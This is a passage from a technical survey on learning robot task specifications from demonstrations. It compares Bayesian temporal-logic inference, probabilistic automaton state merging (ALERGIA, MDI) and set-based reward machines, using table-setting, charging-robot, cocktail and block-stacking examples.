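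The rule only summarizes the likelihood, and the exact penalty for a violation depends on the length of the formula. The true formula has 12 clauses (one "always", eight "eventually" and three "before"), so a demonstration that satisfies it contributes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. The published setting for $\epsilon$ is about 103 for this task, so a violation divides the odds by about 40, which cancels a little over five doublings. At that rate, the four violations cancel about 21 of the 67 doublings, and the odds still strongly favor the fork clause. They would turn against it only if each violation cancelled about 17.

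The prior only weakly penalizes an unneeded order. Under the published settings, adding "fork before spoon" to the true order divides its prior probability by about 2.6 with chain sets and by 10 with forests. Two demonstrations consistent with the added order are enough to offset the first penalty, and four are enough to offset the second. The better result with chain sets is also weaker than it sounds, because a formula in the top five may not rank first. When Shah and colleagues trained a robot on a posterior from 30 of the table demonstrations, the true formula ranked fourth.

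More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have prevented the unneeded order from being inferred. If one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations, any order that people follow more than 80% of the time gains more support than it loses, and its net support grows with the size of the training set.

### Chance or habit

Some orders look fixed only by chance. If people placed the free pieces at random, with either order of each pair equally likely, the probability that a given pair came out the same way in all of $n$ demonstrations would be $2 \times (1/2)^n$. With 25 free pairs, the expected number that look fixed is

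$$25 \times 2^{1-n},$$

which is about 1.6 after 5 demonstrations and 0.05 after 10.

Assuming equal odds is a slight simplification, because the large plate tends to come early. Two other pieces have to follow it, so a fork placed at random comes after the large plate three times out of four. If people drew at random from the 6,720 valid orders, on average about 3.3 free pairs would look fixed after 5 demonstrations and 0.6 after 10. Under either assumption, chance makes free pairs look fixed mainly in very small training sets. The third synthetic scenario, which has ten free pairs, is consistent with this, since the equal-odds formula predicts only 0.02 apparently fixed pairs after ten demonstrations.

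An order that people follow out of habit can hold across many demonstrations. The participants put the fork before the spoon in 67 of 71 demonstrations, or 94.4%. If each demonstration independently has a 94.4% chance of following this order, the chance that a learner's ten demonstrations include no exception is $0.944^{10} \approx 0.56$.

The 94% figure may overstate the habit. The clause applies only when the meal calls for a fork, so a demonstration without one satisfies it automatically. But if all 71 demonstrations did include both pieces, a random order would produce four or fewer exceptions less than once in a quadrillion tries. The order would then not be random, but the algorithm still mistakenly treated a regularity in people's behaviour as a requirement of the task.

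Regularities like this are to be expected. Wenzl and Schultheis, in *Optimality and Space in Weakly Constrained Everyday Activities*, use table setting as an example of a task where the order hardly matters, and propose that people still choose the order by preference, in keeping with a "law of less work". The 71 demonstrations also came from only six people, so a few personal preferences could have a large effect on the inferred order. A NIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) raised a related concern that the results came from a single run, although different users would give different demonstrations.

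A larger experiment shows the effect of repetition more directly. In *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) asked 20 students to steer a simulated robot to four coloured diamonds while avoiding two rectangles. The task had four versions with different ordering constraints, and five students worked on each. Every student gave ten demonstrations under each of three conditions, 600 in total.

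In one condition, the layout never changed. Students who could visit the diamonds in any order still gave very similar demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred an order from them. It also failed to find the true formula when the only constraint was blue before green. In another condition, the layout changed at random, and the algorithm did much better on the task with no constraints. This comparison doesn't show whether students in the unchanged layout repeated a route out of habit or because it was still the shortest.

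In the last condition, Sobti and colleagues designed each new layout to test the constraints the algorithm had inferred so far. They chose an order that contradicted the best-supported ones, computed a short path, and placed the diamonds along it in that order, so that the quickest route broke the suspected rule. A student who took that route showed that the rule was unnecessary, while a detour to follow the rule was good evidence that the task required it. With these layouts, the algorithm reached a low error within ten demonstrations on all four tasks. A similar test at a dinner table would leave the spoon within reach and put the fork across the room. The algorithm would still infer the wrong rule if people walked to the fork first out of habit.

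Changing the layout helps because Shah and colleagues' likelihood doesn't include it. A likelihood that models how convenient each order was can give less weight to convenient orders without any change to the room.

### Are extra orders harmless?

Shah and colleagues counted an inferred constraint as incorrect only if it reversed a true one. They classed "fork before spoon" as extra, and wrote that extra orders over-constrain the problem but "do not induce incorrect behaviors".

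In one sense this is true by logic, because adding a clause can only shrink the set of traces a formula accepts. Every trace that satisfies the true formula plus "fork before spoon" also satisfies the true formula, so a robot that completes the task under the longer formula has set the table correctly.

Calling extra orders harmless assumes that the robot can always follow them and complete the task, which depends on the layout. The Craft World agent never finished its task, although its machine also rewarded only correct solutions. That machine restricted the choice of plan, but an unneeded order can also keep an agent from finishing, as in the corridor where iron can be collected only once.

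The table-setting task has a milder version of this problem. When Shah and colleagues ran their learned policy on a real robot arm and hid one piece, the robot placed all the others and then waited for the hidden piece to reappear. If the formula included "fork before spoon", a hidden fork would also keep the robot from placing the spoon.

Extra orders also cause errors when the formula is used to judge someone else's work. The formula with the fork clause rejects four of the 71 demonstrations it was inferred from, all of them correct. Shah and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in another test, where the algorithm learned to classify 24 simulated air-combat exercises. In the journal version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023), the forest prior had an F1 score of 0.66 on one of the three mission objectives, compared with 0.71 for the chain-set prior,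 and the two priors tied on the other objectives. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) The researchers suggest that the forest prior rejects successful missions more often because it favors longer chains. With so few exercises, the difference is only weak evidence.

### Planning for several formulas at once

Shah and colleagues built reward machines that track several candidate formulas together, so a robot doesn't have to commit to the most probable one. In the version they call minimum regret, an episode's reward is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus the total probability of those it violates. If "plate before bowl" has a probability of 0.3 and "bowl, with or without a plate" has a probability of 0.7, placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both and earns 1. Placing only the bowl earns $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

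They tested this on the posterior from 30 table demonstrations, which contained 25 formulas. They chose it because it was the most uncertain. The simulated robot had to place all eight pieces, and each trained policy made 20,000 attempts:

| Formulas in the reward | Different orders used | Attempts that broke a true constraint |
|---|---|---|
| the most probable one | 10,215 | 10,080 |
| the top three | 4,882 | 13 |
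| the top four | 4,253 | 5 |
| all 25, weighted by probability | 1,962 | 3 |

The most probable formula inferred from 30 demonstrations was over-generalised because it lacked one of the true stacking constraints. As a result, about half of the attempts were wrong, and the number of different orders exceeded the 6,720 valid ones. The formula inferred from 71 demonstrations of the same task had an extra constraint.

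Planning for all 25 formulas almost eliminated the violations, but the robot then used only 29% of the valid orders. The learned policy may account for some of this, since it didn't have to try every order that the reward allowed. But the reward also favors using fewer orders, because the safest way to satisfy 25 formulas is to obey the constraints in all of them, including unneeded ones.

### Asking the teacher

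In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) acknowledge that learning from demonstrations alone can over-constrain a robot. To address this, they have the robot perform the task after two demonstrations in a way that the algorithm is uncertain about, and the teacher says whether the result is acceptable. The algorithm then updates its posterior, and the robot tries another uncertain case.

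To choose what to try, the robot estimates the probability that each possible outcome is acceptable by adding up the probabilities of the formulas that accept it. It then picks the outcome with an estimate closest to 0.5. In the plate and bowl example, suppose both formulas also forbid the fork. The robot would learn nothing from placing the plate and then the bowl, which both formulas accept, or from placing the fork, which both reject. Placing only the bowl has an estimated probability of 0.7. If the teacher says yes, "plate before bowl" becomes much less likely, and if the teacher says no, the formula without it becomes less likely. The robot trains on a temporary reward for reaching the outcome it picked.

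Demonstrations can't easily show whether an order is required. A teacher who always puts the plate down first will never show the robot a bowl without a plate, but can easily say whether that would be acceptable. The teacher's rejections also provide negative examples, which successful demonstrations lack.

In simulations with up to five points to visit, Shah and colleagues compared a robot that asked about uncertain cases with one that asked about random attempts and one that learned only from demonstrations, with the same total number of examples. They ran 200 trials for each number of questions from one to six. The robot that asked about uncertain cases came closest to the true formula, and its advantage grew with the number of examples. The robot that learned only from demonstrations was about as confident but less accurate. The researchers suggest that repeated identical demonstrations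 had made the algorithm confident in formulas with too many constraints.

Twenty-seven people then taught a real robot to set a table with up to five objects, using two demonstrations and three questions each. None of the robot's test runs produced an incorrect table. For the 21 people who taught the task with all five objects, the most probable formula was exactly right in 14 cases and differed by one clause in four more. For the six who taught a task with optional and forbidden objects, it was exactly right in two cases and differed by one clause in another two. The study had no comparison group that used demonstrations alone. Its test for errors also could not detect an extra ordering constraint, because a robot that always puts the fork down before the knife still sets the table correctly.

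The robot has to ask early whether a spoon-first table is acceptable. After two demonstrations with the fork first, the clause "fork before spoon" has gained only two doublings, and a single approval of a spoon-first table would outweigh them by the one-cancels-four rule. After all 71 demonstrations, the clause leads by about 46 doublings. The robot would then put the chance that a spoon-first table is acceptable at almost zero, so it would never choose to ask about one.

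## The charging-station robot: one merge threshold, two opposite errors

Unlike Bayesian specification inference, which chooses among formulas of a fixed form, state merging has no fixed set of candidates. How far it generalises depends largely on the merge threshold, which sets how alike two states must be before the learner joins them. Watanabe and colleagues used five demonstrations to teach a simulated robot to recharge, then changed only the threshold. The learned automaton rejected correct ways of recharging at one setting and accepted runs in which the robot charged while wet at another.

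The robot moves on a grid of empty cells, lava, water, drying carpet and charging stations. It has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it has to cross the carpet before charging. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues devised the task and the demonstrations for a different inference method in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017). The traces record every step, including steps onto empty cells.

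### From a counted tree to an automaton

Watanabe and colleagues' learner produces a probabilistic automaton, in which every transition has a probability and every state has a probability of stopping. The automaton accepts a trace if the product of the probabilities along it is above zero. The probabilities are meant to record preferences, so an order that people often demonstrate gets a higher probability than one they rarely demonstrate, but both are acceptable.

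Suppose the learner has ten demonstrations of the bridge task, eight of "wood, iron, factory" and two of "iron, wood, factory". It builds the prefix tree and counts the demonstrations that pass through each state. All ten pass through the start, then eight go to "wood" and two to "iron".

The learner then colours the start state red and its children blue. Red states are a settled part of the final automaton, and blue states are the current candidates for merging. The learner takes a blue state and tests its compatibility with each red state. If a pair passes, the learner merges the two states and adds their counts. If no red state is compatible, the blue state turns red. Any uncoloured children of red states then become blue, and the process repeats until no blue states remain. Finally, the learner divides each transition's count by the total for its state to get the probabilities.

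One merge can force many others. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) gives an example in which merging one pair of states in a six-state tree leaves only two states. An early mistake near the root can therefore remove most of the distinctions in the tree.

### ALERGIA: are the frequencies too different?

The compatibility test is what distinguishes one merging algorithm from another. ALERGIA, which dates from 1994, compares how often each event follows the two states. Let $S(q,a)$ be the share of visits to state $q$ that continue with event $a$, and $C(q)$ the number of visits. As Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *FlexFringe*, give the test, states $q$ and $q'$ are compatible if, for every event $a$,

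$$|S(q,a) - S(q',a)| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{C(q)}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{C(q')}}\right).$$

The test treats stopping as one more event, and every pair of states that the merge would force together must also pass it.

The right-hand side is the largest difference that the test attributes to chance. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the square root is about 1.36. If each state has 1,000 visits, the limit is about 0.09, so a difference of ten percentage points keeps the states separate. If each has 5 visits, the limit is about 1.21. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so every pair passes, even if one state always leads to wood and the other never does. The test can reject a pair of equally visited states only if each has at least 8 visits.

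A pass therefore means only that the data don't show a difference. With few demonstrations, ALERGIA tends to merge states because it has little data about them. Verwer and Hammerschmidt warn that it will nearly always merge infrequent states, which makes those merges somewhat arbitrary.

The ten bridge demonstrations are too few for ALERGIA to separate the start state from the state after "wood". The two states differ by 0.8 in how often wood comes next and by the same amount for iron, but the limit for 10 and 8 visits is 0.91, so they pass the merge test. Merging them forces a merge of "iron" with "wood, iron", which also passes, and the resulting automaton accepts "iron, factory", a bridge without wood. With 1,000 demonstrations in the same proportions, the limit for the first pair falls to 0.09 and ALERGIA rejects the merge. It also rejects every other wrong merge and learns the five-state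 automaton that accepts wood and iron in either order.

ALERGIA is still widely used, and small samples are still a problem for it. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared ways of building automata from the logs of language-model agents in *Automata from Agent Traces*, and named ALERGIA the strongest competitor to their own method among methods that need only positive traces.

### MDI: is the saving worth the loss of fit?

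Thollard, Dupont and de la Higuera (2000), in *Probabilistic DFA Inference Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Minimality*, pointed out that ALERGIA's test only compares pairs of states, so nothing limits how far the finished automaton drifts from the demonstrations as a whole. Their alternative, MDI, measures how each trial merge affects the entire automaton. On a language-modelling task for a travel information service, MDI did significantly better than ALERGIA.

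MDI measures fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p(x)$ is the share of demonstrations that have the trace $x$, and $A(x)$ is the probability that automaton $A$ gives to it, the divergence is

$$D(A) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{A(x)}.$$

It is zero for the prefix tree and rises as the automaton spreads probability over traces that nobody demonstrated. Let $A'$ be the automaton after the merge, and let $|A|$ be the number of transitions. The learner accepts the merge if

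$$\frac{D(A') - D(A)}{|A| - |A'|} < \alpha.$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is thus the most divergence that the learner will accept for each transition it removes. In other words, the learner scores each automaton as $D(A) + \alpha|A|$ and accepts a merge that lowers the score.

For the ten bridge demonstrations, the possible merges near the top of the tree have these costs:

| States merged | Divergence added | Transitions removed | Accepted |
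|---|---|---|---|
| start and "wood" | 1.24 | 1 | if α is above 1.24 |
| start and "iron" | 0.54 | 1 | if α is above 0.54 |
| "wood" and "iron" | 0.50 | 0 | never |
| "wood, iron" and "iron, wood" | 0 | 1 | at any α above 0 |

Below 0.54, MDI makes only the last merge and learns the either-order automaton exactly, from a sample on which ALERGIA fails at its setting of 0.05. At $\alpha = 4$, the merges continue until two states are left. That automaton accepts any amount of wood and iron, including none, followed by a visit to the factory. (These values depend on how a program scales the divergence, so they don't carry over directly to Watanabe and colleagues' settings.)

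Changing the merge threshold can preserve an alternative order that someone demonstrated, but it can't add one that nobody demonstrated. If all ten demonstrations had been "wood, iron, factory", MDI would have returned the chain at every threshold, because a merge removes a transition only where the same event leaves both states, and the chain's three events are all different. ALERGIA at 0.05 would also keep the chain, because ten visits are enough to distinguish its states. With five demonstrations, it would start merging those states and accept bridges with missing materials.

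### Two settings called alpha

ALERGIA and MDI both have a setting called $\alpha$, but raising it has opposite effects. In ALERGIA, a higher $\alpha$ lowers the limit on the right-hand side, so fewer pairs pass and the automaton stays larger. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, explain that this $\alpha$ controls the risk of a wrong refusal, in which the learner keeps apart two states that are really alike. A higher value tolerates more of these errors. In MDI, a higher $\alpha$ lets the learner accept a greater loss of fit for each state it removes, so it merges more.

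Verwer and Hammerschmidt gave FlexFringe, their open-source merging library, 20 traces that all began with one event and ended with another. It merged everything into a single state at the default ALERGIA setting of 0.01 but recovered the correct structure at 0.95. For two states with 20 visits each, that change lowers the limit on how much their frequencies can differ and still allow a merge from 0.73 to 0.27.

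FlexFringe uses one option, "confidence_bound", for both tests, so an engineer who switches from ALERGIA to MDI and keeps tuning in the same direction will get the opposite effect. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) adds to the confusion with AALERGIA, a variant in which raising the parameter $\epsilon$ increases merging. Watanabe and colleagues built their learner on FlexFringe's MDI, so from here on a higher $\alpha$ means more merging.

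### Five demonstrations at 0.4 and at 4

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the charging-station automaton has nine states. As the task requires, it accepts a trace only if the robot reaches a charging station and, once it has been in the water, visits the carpet. But the automaton also requires the robot to reach the charging station in one step after leaving the carpet. Every demonstration that included the carpet happened to do this.

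The extra requirement makes no difference in the layout used for the demonstrations. In a layout where the nearest charging station is five cells from the carpet, the requirement rules out every route that crosses the carpet. A wet robot has to cross the carpet, so it could no longer complete the task.

This is a constraint on timing as well as order, and it can arise only because the traces include empty steps. Without them, a one-step walk and a five-step walk from the carpet would both be recorded as "carpet, charger", and the automaton could not distinguish them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method avoids the problem similarly, because its formulas cannot refer to the next step. Either restriction would also prevent a learner from learning a real deadline.

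Watanabe and colleagues say that more samples would fix the error if the demonstrator didn't intend the deadline, but this is true only if the new samples include a longer walk from the carpet.

At $\alpha = 4$, the same five demonstrations produce an automaton with two states. In the first, the robot can step onto empty cells (probability 0.57), water (0.17) or carpet (0.14) any number of times. Reaching a charging station (0.12) takes it to the second state, where the task is done. This automaton has lost both the deadline after the carpet and the rule about drying.

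Because the drying rule is lost, about 40% of a large set of random traces generated with those probabilities would end with the robot charging while wet. Water is also slightly more probable than carpet, so a planner looking for the most probable trace would send the robot through the water if two routes differed only in that one cell.

This automaton, which Watanabe and colleagues describe as having no regard for safety, handles lava differently from water. In the diagram published earlier in *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2021), no state has a transition for lava, because none of the demonstrations touched it and merging can't create a transition for an event that is nowhere in the tree. Their planner moves the robot only onto cells for which the automaton has a transition, so it would still keep the robot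 off the lava. But a forgiving reward machine made from the same automaton would stay in its current state when the robot touched lava, so the robot could cross it without losing the final reward.

### Choosing the threshold

Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of $\alpha$ an open problem. They used other values elsewhere, such as 1.8 for a robot arm that learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations. One advantage of their method is that a small automaton is readable. A designer can look at the diagram for 0.4, notice the deadline and ask the demonstrator about it. This check is harder with hundreds of states, and it requires someone who already knows the task well enough to recognise the mistake.

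Testing on held-back demonstrations would only partly help. An automaton that is too strict may reject a held-back trace, and one that is too loose will give it a low probability because it spreads probability over many wrong traces. But any accidental feature shared by all the demonstrations will also be in the held-back ones. Here the test could favour the nine-state automaton, because its deadline concentrates probability on the short walk that appears in every demonstration with the carpet.

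### A safety rule that blocks merges

Information from outside the demonstrations can rule out some bad merges. Watanabe and colleagues wrote a safety rule that forbids entering lava and forbids a wet robot from charging until it has crossed the carpet or spent ten steps drying on empty cells. The rule translates into a safety automaton with 12 states.

The learner labels each state in the prefix tree with the state the safety automaton reaches after the same events. It merges two tree states only if they have the same label, however high $\alpha$ is. A state in which the robot is wet and one in which it is dry have different labels, so the learner can't make the merge that erased the drying rule. Forced merges are also safe, because the same event always leads from two states with the same label to states that share a label. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the finished automaton accepts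 no trace that breaks the rule.

With this guard and $\alpha = 4$, the five demonstrations produced an automaton with five states. It kept the drying rule, and the state from which the robot can charge also allows more steps on empty cells and carpet, so the one-step deadline disappeared. The researchers also tried learning without the guard and then removing the unsafe traces from the result. The resulting automaton was equally safe but had 13 states and 36 transitions. Deleting transitions also meant rescaling the probabilities of those that remained, which made the average error in the probabilities about 22 times as large as with the guard.

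This kind of guard makes a high threshold much less dangerous, but it protects only the rules someone has written down. If the designer had forgotten to include drying, the learner would have dropped that requirement despite the guard.

The guard can also preserve a constraint that the task doesn't need. Because the safety rule counts steps since the water, its automaton has one state for a dry robot and eleven for successive stages of drying. Tree states from different stages can't merge, so the learned automaton rejects any walk from the water to the carpet that is longer than the longest one in the demonstrations. In a layout where the carpet is further from the water, it would reject a robot that went straight there to dry. A rule that only required the carpet after water would need just two safety states, and the learner could then merge all the tree states in which the robot is wet.

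Watanabe and colleagues also sampled larger sets of demonstrations from an automaton they had written for the task, and ran the learners at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 5$. The guarded learner had the lowest error and the smallest automata, and none of its automata broke the safety rule. They then picked a learned automaton with a small error and used it to plan routes in new layouts, including one for a robot that could move only diagonally. All the plans were correct, which is good evidence that an accurate automaton transfers to other layouts. It is weaker evidence about automata learned from a handful of demonstrations, because the researchers could pick an accurate one only by comparing it with the right answer.

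### A thousand traces of fish and shipwreck

The underwater robot had far more data. Its task was to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first, while avoiding coral reefs. Watanabe and colleagues encoded this as a probabilistic automaton and sampled 1,000 traces from it. At the start, the probability of the next event was 0.40 for the shipwreck, 0.10 for the fish, and 0.50 for an empty cell, so about 800 traces should have visited the shipwreck first and about 200 the fish.

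Without any safety rule, the learner recovered the four-state structure exactly, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. A planner using the learned automaton sent the robot to the shipwreck and then to the fish. When the researchers moved the fish to a spot on the way to the shipwreck, the planner used the same automaton and sent the robot to the fish first.

The second route depends on the 200 or so traces that began with the fish. If the automaton had only the shipwreck-first path, it would have no transition for meeting the fish at the start. The planner would treat the fish as an obstacle and look for a way around them, and if there was no way around, it would find no plan. With both paths in the automaton, the less common order is allowed but less preferred.

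In a later version, the fish swam freely and the robot had to catch them while avoiding another vehicle. The planner weighed the robot's energy cost against a preference cost, which is higher for less probable traces, and found six best trade-offs. One guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.7. Another allowed an energy cost of up to 59 but kept the preference cost to about 20. The robot completed the task in all 1,000 simulated runs with random fish movements.

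These results show that merging can recover a free order when both orders are well represented in the data. The researchers set the sampling program to visit the fish first one time in five, and demonstrations from people might not represent both orders.

### What happens to a rare order

Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred "fork before spoon" despite four demonstrations to the contrary. A merging learner would keep the spoon-first order in its automaton after even one such demonstration and assign it a low probability, because merging never removes a demonstrated trace. The drawback is that it would also keep a single mistaken demonstration.

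Many programs filter out rare events, which can bring back the unneeded constraint. FlexFringe has an option to treat states with too few visits as sinks, which it leaves out of the finished automaton by default. Cho and colleagues delete any transition that occurs exactly once in the data, unless it is the only way forward from its state. This is a reasonable way to remove one-off digressions from agents' logs, as they intend, but applied to demonstrations of a task, it could delete the only evidence that another order is acceptable.

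Cho and colleagues' method shows that a simple merging rule can also cause the opposite error. It has no threshold and merges all states reached by the same event. On the bridge task, this would merge the states after "wood" and "iron, wood", because both end with wood. If the demonstrations included several of each order, the automaton would accept "wood, factory". The researchers use their automata to predict an agent's next step and to detect failing runs, where tracking only the last event does less harm than it would in a reward.

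### Cocktails from three demonstrations

Watanabe and colleagues also had a robot arm learn to make a cocktail next to a person who sometimes borrowed the bottles. The robot had to pour two liquors in either order and then a third. This is the same partial order as for the iron bridge, with the third liquor in place of the factory. The preferred order of the first two was liquor 0, then liquor 1.

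The learner had only three demonstrations, but the automaton still accepted both orders, probably because the demonstrations included both. From the start state, liquor 0 has a probability of 0.13 and liquor 1 has 0.07, about what one would expect if two demonstrations began with liquor 0 and one with liquor 1. If the sampling odds were two to one, all three demonstrations would begin with the same liquor a third of the time, and the learner would then have no direct evidence that the other order was allowed.

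The researchers also gave the learner a safety rule, which they describe as never observing the third liquor before the other two. The demonstrations therefore didn't have to establish on their own that the third liquor came last, which was the part of the order that mattered. The experiment shows that three demonstrations can be enough with this rule, but not that they would be enough without it.

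The planner computed two strategies from this automaton. One started with liquor 1, which was closer to the robot, and the other with liquor 0, which was preferred. If nobody interfered, the two covered almost the same distance, 3.44 and 3.45. The choice of order mattered more when the person took a bottle. In one run, the robot reached for liquor 1, but the person borrowed it first. The robot poured liquor 0 in the meantime and came back for liquor 1 once the person had returned it. The person then borrowed the third liquor, and the robot waited because nothing else was left to pour.

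## Block stacking: one state for each set of finished sub-goals

In the cocktail experiment, Watanabe and colleagues used a merge threshold to decide which states were alike. A robotics group at Ghent University instead uses a learner with a fixed rule that treats two histories as the same state if the robot has finished the same sub-goals in both, whatever the order. This rule adds some orders that nobody demonstrated, but none of them is wrong for stacking blocks. The rule fails on tasks where the order of earlier steps affects what the robot should do next.

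### Finding sub-goals in recordings

The learners described so far receive traces of named events. The Ghent group starts from recordings, so it first has to work out which moments count as events. It assumes that skilled demonstrators pass through the real sub-goals more often than through other situations. For example, every recording of someone building a particular pyramid includes the finished bottom row, while the arm's path varies. The recordings should therefore be densest at the sub-goals, so a clustering algorithm, which groups similar data points, can find them.

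Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, apply this idea to video. They crop each frame to the tabletop and use an image-recognition network to turn it into a list of numbers. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups frames with similar numbers and discards isolated ones as noise. The frame nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its prototype, a picture a person can check. When the robot later acts, the system counts a sub-goal as reached if the current frame is close enough to its prototype.

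DBSCAN doesn't need the number of sub-goals in advance, but it does need a minimum number of frames per cluster. The researchers tuned this minimum for each task, from 15 for a stack of two blocks to 110 for placing three blocks. A scene that appears in too few frames gets no prototype, so the learned automaton goes straight from the scene before it to the scene after it, without checking what happened in between. The clustering setting can therefore remove an ordering constraint, whether or not the task needs it, before the learner builds the automaton.

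### From finished sub-goals to states

Suppose a task has four sub-goals, a, b, c and d, and the learner gets two demonstrations, abcd and badc. The prefix tree has nine states and accepts only those two orders. Under the Ghent rule, the automaton has seven states, one for each set of finished sub-goals that occurs in a demonstration:

| Finished so far | Possible next |
|---|---|
| nothing | a, b |
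| a | b |
| b | a |
| a and b | c, d |
| a, b and c | d |
| a, b and d | c |
| all four | (done) |

The two demonstrations reach the same state once a and b are both finished. From there the automaton allows either c, which followed ab, or d, which followed ba. It therefore also accepts abdc and bacd, which makes four of the 24 possible orders. It still rejects acbd, because a and c were never the only finished sub-goals in either demonstration.

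Like the charging-station automata, this one gives each transition a probability. If that probability is the share of demonstrations that took the transition, both choices in the table are even, and each of the four orders has a probability of 0.25, including the two that no demonstration used.

If all 24 orders are acceptable, the learner needs at least 12 demonstrations to accept them all. There are six possible pairs of sub-goals, and the robot can complete each pair in two ways, depending on which member comes last. That makes 12 transitions into pairs, and each demonstration contains only one of them. Twelve well-chosen demonstrations are enough, because there are also only 12 transitions out of pairs. A prefix tree would need all 24 orders. In general, the minimum for $n$ free sub-goals is

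$$n \binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

| Free sub-goals | Demonstrations needed by a prefix tree | Demonstrations needed by the set rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 30 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,260 |

The rule doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed for two or three free sub-goals. For ten, it reduces the number enormously but still requires 1,260, which few people would give.

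Illanes and colleagues used the same kind of state for partial-order plans, where they could read the valid transitions off the plan. Van der Aalst, Rubin and colleagues, in *Process Mining*, offer it as one of several options for learning from organisations' event logs. A state can be the sequence of past events, which gives a prefix tree; a bag, which records how often each event happened but not the order; or the set of past events, which gives the Ghent rule.

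An optional step called closing the diamond adds orders without further data. If two events are possible in the same state, and the second is still possible after the first, the learner also allows the first after the second. From the demonstrations acbd and bacd, the set rule alone accepts only those two orders. Both a and b are possible at the start, and a is still possible after b, so closing the diamond allows b after a and adds the order abcd.

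### Why the added orders are safe for blocks

Suppose the task is to complete each sub-goal once, subject to a partial order. Whether the robot can complete a sub-goal c next depends only on whether it has finished everything that must precede c, not on the order in which it did so. Histories with the same finished sub-goals therefore have the same valid continuations, which is exactly the condition for merging them safely into one state. If the demonstrations are correct, every transition in the learned automaton is valid, so it accepts only valid orders. It may still under-generalise and reject some valid orders.

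The guarantee depends on the assumption about the task, since the learner never tests whether two states are alike. In the example, c always followed ab and d always followed ba. If the learner had ten demonstrations of abcd, ten of badc and no others, the chance of such a perfect pairing would be about one in 500,000 if the last two sub-goals came in a random order regardless of the first two. Van der Aalst and colleagues discuss a similar log, with 100 cases each of two combinations and none of the other two that a looser model would allow, and find the looser model hard to justify. The set rule would still produce the looser model from these twenty demonstrations of abcd and badc.

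With human demonstrators, the looser model may still be correct. Two people who each repeat their own favourite order would produce exactly this pattern, even if the task allowed any mixture. With enough data, a statistical merging test would keep the two histories separate and reject the mixtures.

### Two stacks and a missing block

The Ghent group tested its probabilistic automata on a robot arm that builds two stacks of two blocks each. In each stack, the lower block has to be placed before the upper one, which leaves six valid orders. The automaton learned from nine demonstrations accepted all six.

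A prefix tree accepts all six valid orders only if the nine demonstrations include every one. The set rule needs only four suitable demonstrations. One must finish the first stack before starting the second, and another must do the reverse. The other two must begin with both lower blocks, and must differ both in which lower block comes first and in which upper block comes first. If a demonstrator picked one of the six orders at random each time, nine demonstrations would be enough for the set rule 56% of the time and for a prefix tree 19% of the time. But nine demonstrations can also include all six orders, so the correct automaton alone is not evidence that the rule generalised.

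A demonstrator who always finished one stack before starting the other would show the learner only two orders. No demonstration would contain the state where only the two lower blocks are in place, so the automaton would reject all four orders that pass through it.

When the yellow block was missing, the arm replanned. An automaton that accepts several orders makes this possible, because the planner can look for another sub-goal allowed in the current state. All six orders use all four blocks, so replanning can postpone the yellow block but can't skip it. With an automaton that accepted only one order, the arm would have to stop as soon as the yellow block was due.

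The group also compared its learner with one that uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The SAT method ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals. The set rule needs no search because the learner can add states and transitions as it goes through each demonstration. However, the number of possible states doubles with each additional free sub-goal.

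### Reward machines from video

Baert and colleagues' video system uses one state for each prototype scene. A picture of the table shows which blocks are in place, so for these tasks a scene amounts to a set of finished sub-goals. They tested the system on five simulated tasks, and it inferred the correct machine for each. Stacking two blocks and stacking three blocks in a fixed order took one demonstration each. A three-block pyramid, whose two bottom blocks can go down in either order, took two. Placing two blocks at set locations took two demonstrations and placing three took six, the minimums in the table above. A program written to cover every variation generated the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when some orders are missing.

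The reward scheme makes it possible to work out what would happen. Let $d(u)$ be the smallest number of transitions from state $u$ to the goal, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards worth less. For a move from $u$ to $u'$, the agent receives

$$r = r_{\text{goal}} + \gamma\,\gamma^{d(u')} - \gamma^{d(u)},$$

where $r_{\text{goal}}$ is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A transition that brings the agent one step closer earns 0, reaching the goal earns 1, and staying in the same state costs $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{d(u)}$.

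Suppose the machine for placing three blocks was learned from a single demonstration, in the order a, b, c. An agent that places b first stays in the start state and receives the small penalty. When it then places a, it is penalized again, because the machine has no transition from the start state to a scene with both a and b in place. The same happens when it places c. The agent ends with all three blocks in the right places but never receives the reward of 1.

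Baert and colleagues saw a similar failure for a different reason. Errors in matching images to prototypes sometimes kept the machine from advancing after a correct placement, and the agent could then stay stuck in the same state until the episode ended.

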